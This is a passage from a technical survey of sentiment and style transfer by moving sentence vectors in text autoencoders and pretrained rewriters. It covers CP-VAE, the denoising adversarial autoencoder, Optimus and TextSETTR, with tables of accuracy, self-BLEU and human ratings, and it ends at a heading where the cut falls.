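Early attempts to change a sentence's sentiment by moving its vector tended to fail. When the aim was to turn a complaint into praise, a small move gave back the original complaint, and a large one gave praise for something else. Two papers explain this differently. Xu, Cheung and Cao (2020), in *On Variational Learning of Controllable Representations for Text without Supervision*, argue that the moved vector often lands in a part of the space that no training sentence occupies, which the decoder had not been trained to decode. Shen and colleagues (2020) argue that a powerful autoencoder can scatter similar sentences across the space, so even a short move may lead to an unrelated sentence. Each group then built an autoencoder to fix the problem it had described.

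### A coordinate for sentiment

Sentiment was fairly easy to find in a network trained on raw text. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a recurrent language model for a month on 82 million Amazon reviews. The model predicted each byte (roughly one character) from the ones before it. Its hidden state had 4,096 numbers, or units, and one of them tracked sentiment. A threshold on this unit alone classified 92.30% of IMDB film reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier given all 4,096 units.

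Radford and colleagues then fixed the unit at +1 or −1 while the model wrote. The reviews came out mostly positive or mostly negative, although one "negative" sample opens with "Great little item" before the complaint. The model was writing new reviews, so it didn't have to preserve the content of an existing one. The language model was trained without labels, but Radford and colleagues found the "sentiment neuron" by inspecting the weights of classifiers they had trained on labelled reviews.

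The sentiment neuron is not the only place where the model stores sentiment. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, deleted it and retrained the classifier on the remaining units. Accuracy on IMDB fell only from 92.28% to 91.77%, and on a set of short film-review sentences it rose slightly. They also drew 100 units at random 1,000 times, and most of these draws classified the short sentences better than the sentiment neuron alone. Changing a single unit therefore leaves a lot of evidence of the old sentiment in place. An offset vector moves every coordinate, so it might change the rest too.

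Donnelly and Roegiest also found that the last hidden state depends heavily on the sentence's last words, which matters for any encoder that uses that state as the sentence's vector. When they added the word "Wonderful" to the end of every short test sentence, accuracy dropped from 91.76% to 52.17%.

### Moving one number out of eighty

Xu and colleagues looked for a similar coordinate in a sentence autoencoder and tried to use it to rewrite sentences. They trained a β-VAE, a VAE whose penalty term is weighted by β, on Yelp sentences. They set β to 0.35, low enough for the vector to hold a fair amount of content, and gave the encoder extra training to guard against posterior collapse. The vector had 80 numbers. The sign of one of them correctly predicted the sentiment of about 75% of the validation sentences, compared with about 50% for the others.

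They then changed this number and left the other 79 as they were. They moved it by one or two standard deviations, or to the most extreme value it had taken on any training sentence. The table shows the average results and one randomly chosen example, a complaint that "the pizza is offered without toppings" and lacks flavour.

| Size of the move | Accuracy (%) | Self-BLEU | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
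| One standard deviation | 27 | 28 | "the pizza is offered in toppings and it 's lacking in pittsburgh sauce" |
| Two standard deviations | 57 | 12 | "the pizza is more than fresh and your food is lacking in flavor" |
| Most extreme value | 88 | 5 | "the service is a great cut and the food is top notch" (and so on) |

No size of move worked well. Without the extra encoder training, self-BLEU was down to 4 even for the smallest one.

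Xu and colleagues explain the failure by what the decoder sees in training. It receives only vectors from the clouds q(z|x) that the encoder produces for real sentences. If there are N training sentences, the vectors it practises on follow the distribution

q(z) = (1/N) × (the sum of q(z|x) over all training sentences x).

Training never tests the decoder where q(z) is close to zero, so it may produce any text there. Changing one of the vector's 80 numbers while holding the other 79 fixed can easily produce a combination that no training sentence had. They called this explanation the latent vacancy hypothesis and tested it in two ways.

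One test measured the probability of the vectors of 1,000 test sentences under q(z), before and after the move. Larger moves made the vectors less probable. This is weaker evidence of holes than it looks, because pushing a coordinate to its extreme makes a vector improbable in any bell-shaped distribution, even one without holes.

In the other test, Xu and colleagues checked whether the occupied part of the space is in one piece. They sorted 100,000 vectors into overlapping bands by the sum of their coordinates, grouped nearby vectors within each band, drew each group as a dot, and joined two dots if their groups shared a vector. The dots formed one connected network for a β-VAE trained on pictures of handwritten characters, but fell into many separate pieces for the β-VAE trained on text, however coarse or fine the bands were. This result supports the hypothesis more directly. However, the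 test compared text with only one set of rather simple pictures, and the grouping step used the same radius for every model, so a text space that was merely more spread out could also have looked fragmented.

Li, Peng and Lin (2021), in *On the Latent Holes of VAEs for Text Generation*, looked at the same problem from the decoder's side. They took two nearby vectors, decoded both, and computed

(distance between the two outputs) / (distance between the two vectors).

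An unusually large value marks a hole, a place where a tiny step changes the text a lot. Across five VAEs and four datasets, they found holes densely spread through the space, and models with more holes produced worse text. But they concluded that the holes were not vacant, because the decoder's output there still carried useful information. So it seems safer to say that the text changes abruptly in many places than that the decoder has no useful information there.

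### CP-VAE: a triangle without gaps

The remedy that Xu and colleagues propose is to make the part of the space that matters for sentiment so small that the training sentences can fill it. Their model, CP-VAE (constrained posterior VAE), splits the 80 numbers into two parts. A group of 64 comes from a recurrent encoder and holds the details of the wording. The other 16 must have an average position of the form

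μ = p₁e₁ + p₂e₂ + p₃e₃,

where the p's are positive and add up to 1. This confines μ to a triangle with corners e₁, e₂ and e₃. The network learns the corners and each sentence's position between them, without labels.

Two extra training terms keep the triangle usable. The first keeps the corners at right angles to each other as seen from the origin, each with a squared length of α = 100. This also rules out the usual form of posterior collapse. The VAE penalty includes half the squared length of μ, which is at least α/6 (about 17) anywhere in such a triangle, so the penalty can't reach zero. But the penalty is smallest at the centre of the triangle, so sentences would tend to gather there. The second term counters this by comparing the encoder's raw output for a sentence with that sentence's position in the triangle and with the positions of a few random sentences. It requires the output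 to match the sentence's own position better than the others by a margin, which pushes different sentences apart until they cover the triangle.

To make a sentence positive, Xu and colleagues overwrite its 16 numbers with the positive corner and decode. They identify this corner by encoding ten positive and ten negative sentences, so "without supervision" in their title means without labels in training. Unlike the earlier formula, which adds a vector, this method gives every sentence the same 16 numbers wherever it started, so there is no strength λ to choose.

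CP-VAE reached an accuracy of 60.2% with a self-BLEU of 33.7. The β-VAE had a similar accuracy, 57.5%, at two standard deviations, but a self-BLEU of only 11.7. The filled triangle may not explain all of this difference, because CP-VAE also computes its 16 numbers from averaged GloVe vectors, which bring in word knowledge from elsewhere. When Xu and colleagues computed the numbers from the raw text with a recurrent encoder, all the sentences ended up at one corner. A test that kept the architecture and the GloVe vectors but removed the term that spreads the sentences out gives better evidence for the vacancy hypothesis. The corners were left nearly empty, and accuracy fell to 12.3%. Accuracy fell similarly, to 10.8%, without the term that keeps the corners apart, because the positive and negative corners then coincided.

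In a further test, Xu and colleagues compared CP-VAE with systems trained on sentiment labels.

| System | Accuracy (%) | Self-BLEU | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CP-VAE with GloVe | 66.7 | 35.5 | 67.8 |
| CP-VAE with BERT | 55.4 | 48.4 | 47.6 |
| Cross-aligned autoencoder | 74.0 | 20.7 | 103.6 |
| Delete and Retrieve | 88.1 | 36.7 | 85.5 |
| Human rewrites | 70.1 | 25.3 | 63.7 |

BERT, a pretrained language model, here replaces GloVe as the source of the 16 numbers. CP-VAE kept more of the wording than the cross-aligned autoencoder and wrote more fluently, but its accuracy was lower. Delete and Retrieve, the system from *Delete, Retrieve, Generate*, beat the GloVe version on both accuracy and self-BLEU. Xu and colleagues still rank CP-VAE above it because of GLEU, a relative of BLEU that they consider closer to human judgement. On Yelp, only the BERT version has a higher GLEU score than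 Delete and Retrieve, 9.6 against 7.9. The GloVe version scored 7.5, less than the 8.4 for copying the input, so GLEU gives little reason to prefer that version.

The rewrites often get the sentiment right but some details wrong. For example, CP-VAE turned praise for "a fun atmosphere and terrific food" into a complaint about "a terrible atmosphere and coffee".

### Why similar sentences can end up far apart

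Shen and colleagues began with an adversarial autoencoder (AAE), which doesn't suffer from posterior collapse. Its encoder maps each sentence to one point. A discriminator learns to distinguish these points from random draws from a fixed bell-shaped distribution, while the encoder learns to make the two indistinguishable. If the encoder succeeds, the points together fill the distribution and should leave no large holes. Vector arithmetic on the AAE still worked badly.

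Shen and colleagues showed in a toy experiment that an autoencoder can meet its training objective perfectly and still produce vectors that are useless for arithmetic. They drew five random sequences of 50 zeros and ones, and made 100 noisy copies of each by flipping every digit with probability 0.2. Two copies of the same original differ in 16 places on average, and copies of different originals in 25, so the data fall into five clear clusters. They then trained an AAE to encode each sequence as a two-dimensional vector. It reconstructed all 500 sequences perfectly, and the discriminator did no better than chance, but the vectors from different clusters were thoroughly mixed.

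Their theoretical explanation rests on three assumptions.

1. The encoder can learn any assignment of sentences to points.
2. The decoder can learn any distribution over sentences, as long as it changes gradually with z: |log p(x|z₁) − log p(x|z₂)| ≤ L‖z₁ − z₂‖ for some constant L.
3. The discriminator has done its job, so the points are in effect random draws from the bell shape, and the encoder only decides which sentence gets which point.

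By Theorem 1, every one-to-one assignment of sentences to latent vectors z allows the same best reconstruction score. If we take the best decoder for one assignment and relabel the sentences in its output to fit another, the new decoder scores exactly as well and changes just as gradually with z. The objective depends only on whether the decoder can distinguish the sentences, not on what they look like. The training loss would be the same whether "The soup was cold" sat next to "the soup was bland" or next to a remark about parking.

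In an appendix, Shen and colleagues report that, in practice, even an untrained recurrent encoder with random weights places similarly worded sentences near each other. They suspect that training for reconstruction alone wouldn't undo this. If so, much of the disorder in the AAE presumably comes from forcing the encoded sentences to fit a Gaussian distribution.

### Reconstructing sentences from damaged copies

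Shen and colleagues' fix is a small change to training. They delete each word of a sentence with probability 0.3 before encoding it, and train the decoder to produce the complete sentence. They call the resulting model the denoising adversarial autoencoder (DAAE). They delete words only during training, not when the model is used.

The sentences "the soup was cold" and "the soup was bland" differ only in their last word, as do "our waiter was late" and "our waiter was rude". Suppose these four sentences have to be assigned to four points, two close together on the left and two close together on the right. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that the damage turns each sentence into the other one about the same subject half of the time.

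If both soup sentences are on the left, a decoder given a point on the left can assign each a probability of about 1/2. If each side has one soup sentence and one waiter sentence, the decoder can't change its output much between two points so close together, so it has to allow for all four sentences and gives each about 1/4. The average log-probability is −0.69 in the tidy arrangement and −1.39 in the mixed one, so the tidy one now scores better in training. Theorem 2 proves this for any four sentences of this kind, provided the points within each pair are close enough and the pairs are far enough apart.

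Theorem 3 extends the argument to n sentences in clusters of size K, where the damage can turn a sentence into any member of its own cluster with equal probability. Let s(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), which rises from 1/2 at t = 0 towards 1. For an encoder E, the best achievable denoising score is at most

(1/n²) × Σ log s(L‖E(xᵢ) − E(xⱼ)‖) − log K,

where the sum runs over all pairs of sentences from different clusters. A pair adds −0.69 to the sum if its two points coincide and almost nothing if they are far apart. With five equal clusters, four fifths of all pairs are from different clusters, so piling everything onto one spot would lower the limit by about 0.55. No term in the formula pulls the members of a cluster together. That happens indirectly, because the available points are fixed: once different clusters have taken distant regions, each cluster's own members have to share one.

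In the toy experiment, the DAAE separated the five clusters and reconstructed every sequence when the input was intact. On Yelp, Shen and colleagues took each sentence's ten nearest neighbours by edit distance (the number of word changes needed to turn one sentence into the other) and checked how many were also neighbours in the vector space. The DAAE recovered 1.5 to 2 times as many as the AAE. For a sentence praising a waitress called Katie, the DAAE's five nearest neighbours all praised a member of staff, while the AAE's included sentences about a cashier who didn't smile and a bland crab sandwich.

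### Tense and sentiment with the DAAE

Shen and colleagues then tried offset vectors. For tense, they computed the offset from 100 past-tense and 100 present-tense sentences, and used a parser to check whether the tense had changed.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Self-BLEU | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARAE | 17.2 | 55.7 | 59.1 |
| β-VAE | 49.0 | 43.5 | 44.4 |
| AAE | 9.7 | 82.2 | 37.4 |
| AAE with noise added to the vector | 43.6 | 37.5 | 55.8 |
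| DAAE | 50.3 | 54.3 | 32.0 |

The AAE mostly returned its input. The DAAE changed the tense about as often as the β-VAE and kept more of the sentence. In "i enjoy hanging out in their hookah lounge", it changed "enjoy" to "enjoyed" and kept the rest, while the β-VAE's output mentioned "backyard springs salad". But the DAAE also turned "i reported this twice and nothing was done" into "i hate this pizza and nothing done".

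Human annotators compared how well the DAAE and the β-VAE changed the tense of 200 sentences. They preferred the DAAE's output for 48 and the β-VAE's for 25, found both good for 26 and both bad for 67, and set aside 34 whose tense could not sensibly change. Counting the outputs that were preferred or rated good, the DAAE succeeded on 74 of the remaining 166 sentences. That is 44.6%, which is not high for a change that often affects only one verb. The β-VAE succeeded on 51, or 30.7%.

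Shen and colleagues used the same procedure for sentiment, again with 100 sentences per class, but also tried multiplying the offset vector by 1.5 and 2. They didn't ask people to judge these rewrites.

| Model | Strength λ | Accuracy (%) | Self-BLEU | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAE | 1 | 7.2 | 86.0 | 33.7 |
| AAE | 1.5 | 25.1 | 59.6 | 59.5 |
| AAE | 2 | 57.5 | 27.4 | 139.8 |
| DAAE | 1 | 36.2 | 40.9 | 40.0 |
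| DAAE | 1.5 | 73.6 | 18.2 | 54.1 |
| DAAE | 2 | 91.8 | 7.3 | 61.8 |
| Cross-aligned autoencoder | – | 81.7 | 12.4 | 38.4 |

At equal accuracy, the DAAE and the AAE keep about the same amount of the original wording, although the DAAE looks far better at changing sentiment when the two are compared at equal strength. At 57.5% accuracy, the AAE has a self-BLEU of 27.4, and a straight line between the DAAE's first two rows puts it at about 28. The gain from denoising is in fluency, since the DAAE's perplexity at that point would be about 48 and the AAE's is 140. In one printed example, at twice the offset, the AAE changed a complaint that a woman was "extremely rude to me" into "extremely rude to muffins", while the DAAE wrote "this staff is amazing", which is fluent and positive but no longer about the woman.

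The same calculation works for the cross-aligned autoencoder, which was trained on sentiment labels. At that model's accuracy of 81.7%, the DAAE would have a self-BLEU of about 13, against 12.4 for the cross-aligned autoencoder. The difference is negligible given how much such scores vary between training runs. Matching the cross-aligned autoencoder is impressive because the DAAE used labels on only 100 sentences per class, after training was over. It is still a limited success, because the cross-aligned autoencoder kept so little of its input and its output was more fluent, with a perplexity of 38.4 against roughly 57. By λ = 1.5, where the DAAE first changes the sentiment reliably, most of the original word sequences are gone.

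The best individual rewrites came from small shifts. At λ = 1, "the food is entirely tasteless and slimy" became "the food is tremendous and fresh", which is almost ideal, but at λ = 2 the same sentence became "the food is gigantic".

### Noise on the words themselves

Deleting words has an obvious weakness for sentiment. "The food was good" and "the food was bad" both turn into "the food was", so denoising pulls two opposite opinions towards the same place. Narasimhan, Dey and Desarkar (2022), in *Towards Robust and Semantically Organised Latent Representations for Unsupervised Text Style Transfer*, therefore blur the words instead of removing them. The encoder of such a model starts by looking up a vector for each word, its embedding e. They replace it by

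e′ = e + s‖e‖u,

where u is a random direction of length 1, and s is a random number from a bell curve around zero with standard deviation ζ/3. With ζ = 2, the noise is typically about half as long as the embedding. Words with similar embeddings become hard to tell apart, so sentences that differ only in such words should end up close together. They named the model EPAAE (embedding-perturbed adversarial autoencoder). Some versions also delete words.

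Narasimhan and colleagues checked this with 1,950 artificial sentences such as "the man said the pasta is spicy", where they count "spicy" as a complaint. In the DAAE, the nearest neighbour of that sentence was one in which the man called the pasta good. In EPAAE, it was one in which he called the staff spicy, which is still a complaint by their definition. The advantage was less consistent on real data. In the tense and dialogue datasets, sentences with the opposite label were closer neighbours in EPAAE than in the DAAE.

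They then ran vector arithmetic on seven datasets with six models: three versions of EPAAE, the DAAE, a β-VAE and an AAE with noise on the sentence vector. They computed the offset vectors from all the labelled sentences, not from 100 per class.

| Dataset | What changes | Accuracy of the six models (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Tenses | past, present or future | 99.9–100 |
| Voices | active or passive | 97.5–99.3 |
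| PP removal | with or without a prepositional phrase | 93.2–95.5 |
| Yelp | sentiment | 74.9–81.9 |
| DNLI | logical relation between two sentences | 51.3–60.4 |
| SciTail | logical relation between two sentences | 42.2–57.0 |
| SNLI | logical relation between two sentences | 48.0–52.3 |

The results depended much more on the attribute than on the model. The last three datasets contain pairs of sentences that, for example, agree with or contradict each other. To make a pair contradictory, a model has to change the second sentence in a way that depends on the first. Contradicting "two women are hugging" takes different words from contradicting "a dog is in the water", so it's not surprising that a single offset vector does badly on these datasets.

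On Yelp, EPAAE preserved somewhat more of the input's content than the DAAE at similar accuracy. EPAAE had an accuracy of 80.8% and an overlap with the input of 0.193, compared with 81.2% and 0.167 for the DAAE. Overlap was measured on a scale from 0 to 1, using a version of BLEU that counts only single words and pairs of words and is therefore more lenient than the usual one. The near-perfect accuracy on tense also came with a loss of content. The DAAE's overlap there was only 0.263. It put "spiegel was 80 controlled" into the future tense as "42 will be advanced", while EPAAE wrote "spiegel will be 80 controlled".

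Narasimhan and colleagues also asked three people to compare the DAAE's and EPAAE's rewrites of 200 sentences from each of three datasets. Both models' rewrites used twice the offset vector.

| Dataset | EPAAE better | DAAE better | Both good | Both bad | No majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 47 | 34 | 16 | 75 | 28 |
| Tenses | 59 | 45 | 17 | 63 | 16 |
| SNLI | 90 | 52 | 4 | 35 | 19 |

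People preferred EPAAE to the DAAE on all three. But on Yelp and tense, the most common verdict was that both rewrites were bad. If every vote for EPAAE is counted as a success, it succeeded on 63 of the 172 Yelp sentences with a majority verdict (37%) and on 41% of the tense sentences. Measured by classifiers, the success rates of the three versions of EPAAE were 75–81% on Yelp and 100% on tense. Most of the difference must be due to problems that a classifier of the target attribute doesn't measure, such as lost content and broken grammar.

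### Whole reviews

Sentiment arithmetic on models trained without labels reached its highest accuracy on longer texts, excluding the shifts that destroyed the content. *Towards Generating Long and Coherent Text with Multi-Level Latent Variable Models* (Shen, Celikyilmaz and colleagues, 2019), which shares no authors with the DAAE paper, introduced a VAE for entire reviews. Its decoder has two levels. One turns the review's vector into a plan vector for each sentence, and the other writes the words of that sentence. The researchers computed the offset vector from the positive and negative reviews in the training data and added it to the vectors of 1,000 negative reviews. A classifier labeled 83.4% of the resulting reviews positive.

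That figure covers only one of the three things a rewrite has to do. The team reported no score for content or fluency, didn't try to make positive reviews negative, and didn't compare its system with any other. They say the specific content is not fully retained, and the printed example shows this. A disappointed customer calls a restaurant "incredibly vegetarian vegan friendly" and likes its sangria, while the rewrite recommends the pork belly.

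The model's training figures suggest that it could hardly have done better. On Yelp, the version with two layers of latent vectors had a penalty term of 6.8, which is an upper limit on the average information, in natural units, that the vectors carry about a review. That is enough to distinguish about 900 reviews (e^6.8), so the vectors could record sentiment and the type of business but not details such as the sangria.

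### Noise in later autoencoders

Later text autoencoders built for other purposes have had the same brittleness. *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) compresses four tokens (words or pieces of words) into one vector, so that a language model can predict a vector at a time instead of a token. When the autoencoder was trained only to reconstruct text, it was accurate, but its vector space was so irregular that a slight error in a vector could produce unrelated text. The researchers added a weak VAE penalty and, during training, hid 15% of the input tokens and zeroed 15% of the vector. The decoder then recovered more than 99.9% of the tokens even with considerable noise on the vector. *Cosmos* (2025), an autoencoder for another kind of text generator, also disturbs activations and randomly zeroes features to smooth its space.

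Robust decoding, however, doesn't ensure that points on a straight line between two vectors decode to meaningful text. *Repurposing Pre-trained LLMs as High Fidelity Continuous Text Autoencoders*, a 2026 paper, describes autoencoders whose output hardly changes under moderate noise. When the noise had a standard deviation of 1, the output stayed at least 99% similar, word for word, to the noise-free output. Decoding the point halfway between the vectors of two texts often produced recognisable, locally coherent phrases, but these seemed to be recombined pieces of the two texts and did not reliably preserve their meaning.

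## Pretrained models that need labels only when used (2020–2021)

The autoencoders described so far learned English only from the kind of short text they would rewrite. From 2020, researchers could start with networks already trained on huge amounts of general text, which should make outputs like "the food is gigantic" rarer. But a stronger decoder also makes posterior collapse more likely.

### Optimus: BERT and GPT-2 joined by a vector

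Li, Gao and colleagues (2020) built *OPTIMUS*, a VAE whose encoder starts from BERT's weights and whose decoder starts from GPT-2's. They trained it on 1.99 million unlabeled sentences from Wikipedia.

GPT-2 has no input for a sentence vector z, so Li and colleagues added two. One converts z into an extra item for each of GPT-2's 12 layers, which the layer can draw on as if it were an earlier word. The other adds a projection of z to the embedding of every word. Adding the extra item worked much better than changing the embeddings, and the final model uses both. To counter posterior collapse, they combined a penalty threshold with a penalty weight that goes through ten cycles. In each cycle the weight stays at zero for the first half, rises to one, and stays there for the last quarter.

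This prevented the collapse. On whole Yelp reviews, Optimus had a perplexity of 22.8, compared with about 40 to 48 for earlier, smaller VAEs and 23.4 for GPT-2. Its penalty term was 15.1, more than twice the 6.8 of the two-level VAE for reviews. The vector held only an estimated 7.7 nats of information, enough to tell about 2,100 reviews apart but far too little to record the details of a long one.

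Li and colleagues then applied the word-analogy formula to whole sentences:

z_D = z_B − z_A + z_C.

In one example, A is "a girl makes a silly face" and B is "two soccer players are playing soccer".

| What sentence C describes | Decoded result D |
|---|---|
| Girl posing for the camera | "two soccer players are at a soccer game" |
| Boy in the bath | "two baseball players are at the baseball diamond" |
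| Boy having soup | "two men are in baseball practice" |

The results are fluent, and each has a plural subject and a sport, as in B, but none mentions the bath or the soup. As with single word pairs, the offset includes unrelated differences, and A and B differ in almost everything. Another pair turned "a small dog is in water" into a sentence that begins "a little girl is a golden retriever". Li and colleagues give examples of this arithmetic but no scores, so it's hard to say how often it works.

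They did report 99.8% sentiment accuracy on Yelp, but on a different task. They trained a separate network on sentiment labels to produce vectors for new positive or negative reviews, so there was no input sentence whose content had to be preserved.

Li and colleagues say that the compact vector makes long or complex sentences hard to represent. But *Formal Semantic Control over Language Models* (2026) still presents Optimus as a representative language VAE.

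### TextSETTR: learning style from the previous sentence

Riley, Constant and colleagues (2020), in *TextSETTR*, avoided compressing a whole sentence into one vector. They started from T5, a pretrained model that takes text as input and generates text as output. T5's encoder produces a hidden state for every token, and the decoder can use all of them. They added a second encoder, the style extractor, which averages its hidden states into a single vector of 1,024 numbers. The model adds this style vector to each of the main encoder's hidden states before decoding.

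The arithmetic changes only the style vector. The sentence reaches the decoder separately, so the model can keep details such as a skateboard or a waiter that a single-vector autoencoder would have lost. Preserving content is therefore much easier for TextSETTR than for the DAAE, but TextSETTR is a less direct test of whether one can edit a sentence's own representation.

If the decoder receives the full sentence, though, it could copy it and ignore the style vector. Riley and colleagues therefore damage the sentence during training and give the model the preceding sentence as a clue to the style. They assume that style changes slowly, so neighbouring sentences usually share it. For example, both sentences are negative in a review that reads "Our waiter was late. The soup was cold."

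1. The style extractor reads the first sentence, undamaged, and outputs a style vector.
2. The encoder reads a damaged copy of the second sentence, perhaps "The soup was".
3. The decoder tries to write the original second sentence, using the encoder's states with the style vector added.

If the style vector records that the reviewer is complaining, "cold" is a better guess than "delicious". Training therefore rewards the extractor for recording sentiment, without using star ratings, but also for recording anything else that neighbouring sentences share, including the topic. Riley and colleagues acknowledge this, and use "style" to mean whatever attribute one intends to change.

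They tried several kinds of damage. "Noise" drops some tokens and replaces others with the tokens at the same positions in a random sentence. Each sentence gets its own drop rate and replacement rate, both drawn from between 20% and 60%. They also tried shuffling tokens, which didn't help.

Noise produces broken sentences, but the sentences people want rewritten are usually intact. In back-translation, a technique from machine translation, the current model rewrites a sentence in the style of a random other sentence, then has to recover the original from that rewrite. Noisy back-translation applies noise before the rewriting. For example, noise might remove the last word of "The soup was cold", and the model might then produce "The soup was delicious" in the style of a happy customer's sentence. The model must then restore "cold", given the remark about the waiter. This is close to the real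 task, in which most words should stay and a few don't fit the requested style.

### Limiting how much changes

Early versions often changed the input far too little or far too much. Riley and colleagues dealt with this by giving the decoder an add rate and a delete rate, which specify how much to change. The add rate is the share of output tokens that are absent from the input, and the delete rate is the share of input tokens that are absent from the output. Changing "the soup was cold" to "the soup was delicious" adds one word of four and deletes one of four, so both rates are 25%.

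During training, the decoder receives a range around each true rate, with a random width and position. The user chooses the ranges when rewriting, such as 10–30% for light editing or 20–40% for somewhat more.

This control also affected training, as the following scores on Amazon reviews show. All the models used ranges of 20–40% for the final rewriting.

| Training tasks | Accuracy (%) | Self-BLEU |
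|---|---|---|
| Noise | 23.4 | 84.4 |
| Noise and back-translation | 13.3 | 98.7 |
| Noisy back-translation | 70.0 | 27.8 |
| Noise and noisy back-translation | 73.7 | 34.7 |
| Noise and back-translation, with random rates | 71.4 | 42.4 |

The second combination copied nearly everything. In those runs, Riley and colleagues had set both rates to zero for the rewriting step inside training, which is the setting for changing nothing. When they later used random rates for that step, ordinary back-translation worked as well as the noisy kind, and arguably better, since it kept more of the input at similar accuracy.

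The rate control had little effect on the averages. A model without it scored 71.5% and 39.4. But 14.6% of that model's outputs on the development data were exact copies, compared with 0.9% for the model with it.

### The shift, and the results on Amazon

To change a sentence x, Riley and colleagues extract its style vector v(x) and the style vectors of between 1 and 100 exemplars per class. The decoder then receives

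v(x) + λ (mean of target exemplars − mean of source exemplars).

Strengths λ between 1 and 10 generally worked well, depending on the attribute and the exemplars. The main sentiment test used λ = 8 and 100 exemplars per class.

The model was trained on pairs of adjacent lines from Amazon product reviews, without the star ratings. Training used 5.1 million of the 23.6 million available pairs, and a sample of 0.6 million gave nearly the same scores. The only labels used were those of the exemplars and, indirectly, those of the development data used to choose settings. The classifier that scored the rewrites was right on 87.8% of real development sentences, so these accuracies are noisier than those on Yelp.

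| System | Sentiment labels in training | Accuracy (%) | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextSETTR, rates 20–40% | no | 73.7 | 34.7 |
| TextSETTR, rates 10–30% | no | 54.0 | 55.8 |
| CP-VAE with GloVe | no | 51.1 | 35.5 |
| CP-VAE with BERT | no | 36.3 | 39.8 |
| Cross-aligned autoencoder | yes | 68.2 | 2.9 |
| Delete and Retrieve | yes | 49.4 | 56.9 |
| B-GST | yes | 60.2 | 54.2 |

TextSETTR clearly beats both versions of CP-VAE and the cross-aligned autoencoder, which kept almost none of its input's wording on this dataset. With light editing, TextSETTR is about level with Delete and Retrieve. B-GST, a rewriter built on a pretrained language model, is slightly ahead of TextSETTR. Linear interpolation between TextSETTR's two settings gives a self-BLEU of about 49 at B-GST's accuracy, 5 points below B-GST's. This gap is within the variation Tikhonov and colleagues found between training runs,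 so it could be due to chance.

TextSETTR trails a rewriter by Lample and colleagues, which did use labels, by more than Riley and colleagues suggest when they say it comes close. Lample's system had an accuracy of 82.6% and a self-BLEU of 54.8, while TextSETTR reached 83.6% with a self-BLEU of 39.4, or 72.7% with 60.2. At equal accuracy, TextSETTR's self-BLEU is about 13 points lower. But in half of this test the system has to leave the sentiment unchanged, which the offset formula was not designed to do.

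Three annotators also rated rewrites of 200 sentences in each direction, on scales from 1 to 5.

| System | Sentiment change | Content | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextSETTR, rates 20–40% | 2.5 | 2.6 | 4.0 |
| TextSETTR, rates 10–30% | 2.0 | 3.5 | 2.9 |
| B-GST | 2.2 | 2.9 | 3.6 |
| Delete and Retrieve | 2.5 | 3.1 | 3.3 |

Annotators rated TextSETTR about as good as the systems trained on labels. At 20–40%, it changed the sentiment as much as Delete and Retrieve and wrote more fluently, but kept less of the content. All four average ratings for sentiment were below the middle of the scale. Fluency may have been low at 10–30% because some sentences needed more changes than that range allowed.

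### Why subtract the source mean?

Riley and colleagues also tested a simpler procedure, "overwrite style", in which the decoder receives the average style of positive sentences and rewrites the input in that style. With rates of 10–30%, this lowered accuracy from 54.0% to 25.3%, while self-BLEU, which measures how much of the input is kept, stayed at 55.8.

They expected it to do badly because the target mean replaces everything about the input's style, including its formality and dialect. That is a disadvantage, but losing a sentence's formality shouldn't make it less positive. Accuracy probably dropped because the test removed the strength λ along with the subtraction. The mean of positive reviews contains everything they share with negative ones, such as being about products, so multiplying it by 8 would amplify that too. Subtracting the source mean removes most of the shared part, and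 one can then amplify what remains.

Amplification matters because sentiment makes up a small part of the style vector. After training, two Amazon lines with opposite sentiment were on average only 4.7% farther apart than two lines with the same sentiment. Lines about different product categories were 8.1% farther apart than lines about the same category, so the "style" vector separates products more clearly than opinions. Let D be the typical distance between two lines of the same sentiment. If these are ordinary straight-line distances, the positive and negative means are about

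√(1.047² − 1) × D ≈ 0.31D

apart. At λ = 8, the shift is therefore about 2.5D, well beyond the usual distance between two reviews. In an autoencoder, a shift that large would probably destroy the sentence. TextSETTR can tolerate it because the words arrive separately and the rates limit how many of them change.

The same estimate helps explain how many exemplars are enough. By the averaging formula given earlier, the sampling error in the offset is about D/√N for N exemplars per class, which is 0.1D for 100 and 0.03D for 1,000. Both are well below the offset's size of 0.31D, and going from 100 to 1,000 exemplars brought only a small gain, to 74.5% and a self-BLEU of 37.2. With four random exemplars per class, the error would be about 0.5D, larger than the offset. Riley and colleagues chose their four by hand and lowered λ to 4, and still got 52.4% with a self-BLEU of 44.2. Careful selection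 can evidently make up for having few exemplars, presumably because hand-picked ones can match in topic.

### One model for several attributes

Nothing in TextSETTR's training refers to sentiment, so the same model can change other attributes when given different exemplars. Riley and colleagues trained a second version on general web text and also tried it on formality, politeness, emotiveness and British or American dialect. For sentiment, the printed examples used one exemplar per class, "Five stars, I love it" and "Zero stars, I hate it", with λ = 3. The model changed "I was pretty impressed with the results" to "I was pretty disappointed with the results".

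These examples are selected successes. On the Amazon test, the general model reached 44.9% accuracy with a self-BLEU of 54.4. The version trained on reviews was about 9 percentage points more accurate at a similar self-BLEU. The dialect examples also show that the vector holds much besides style. To make a sentence British, the model changed senators returning to Washington into MPs returning to Westminster.

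*Towards Universality in Multilingual Text Rewriting*, a 2021 follow-up, extended the approach to many languages with a model called the Universal Rewriter. It could change the sentiment of a sentence in one language using exemplars from another. In *Few-shot Controllable Style Transfer for Low-Resource Multilingual Settings*, Krishna, Nathani and colleagues (2021) used it to change the formality of Hindi sentences, but 45.5% of the outputs were exact copies of the input, even at the best strength.

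They suggest two reasons, which would also apply to TextSETTR. A model trained to repair random damage may learn to correct errors, which a fluent sentence doesn't have. The model is also trained with the style vector of a single sentence, but in use it receives a difference between averages, which did not occur in training. Krishna and colleagues confirmed that the Universal Rewriter did much worse without the subtraction. However, adding the input's own style vector, the v(x) in TextSETTR's formula, increased copying, so they left it out.

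The DiffUR model trains on differences from the start. It paraphrases a sentence and subtracts the paraphrase's style vector from the original's. Because the two sentences mean the same thing, the subtraction removes most of the information about topic. The model then learns to use this difference to turn the paraphrase back into the original. The best version of DiffUR scored two to three times as high as the Universal Rewriter on formality and on mixing English into other languages.

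### AutoBot: a bottleneck on a frozen encoder

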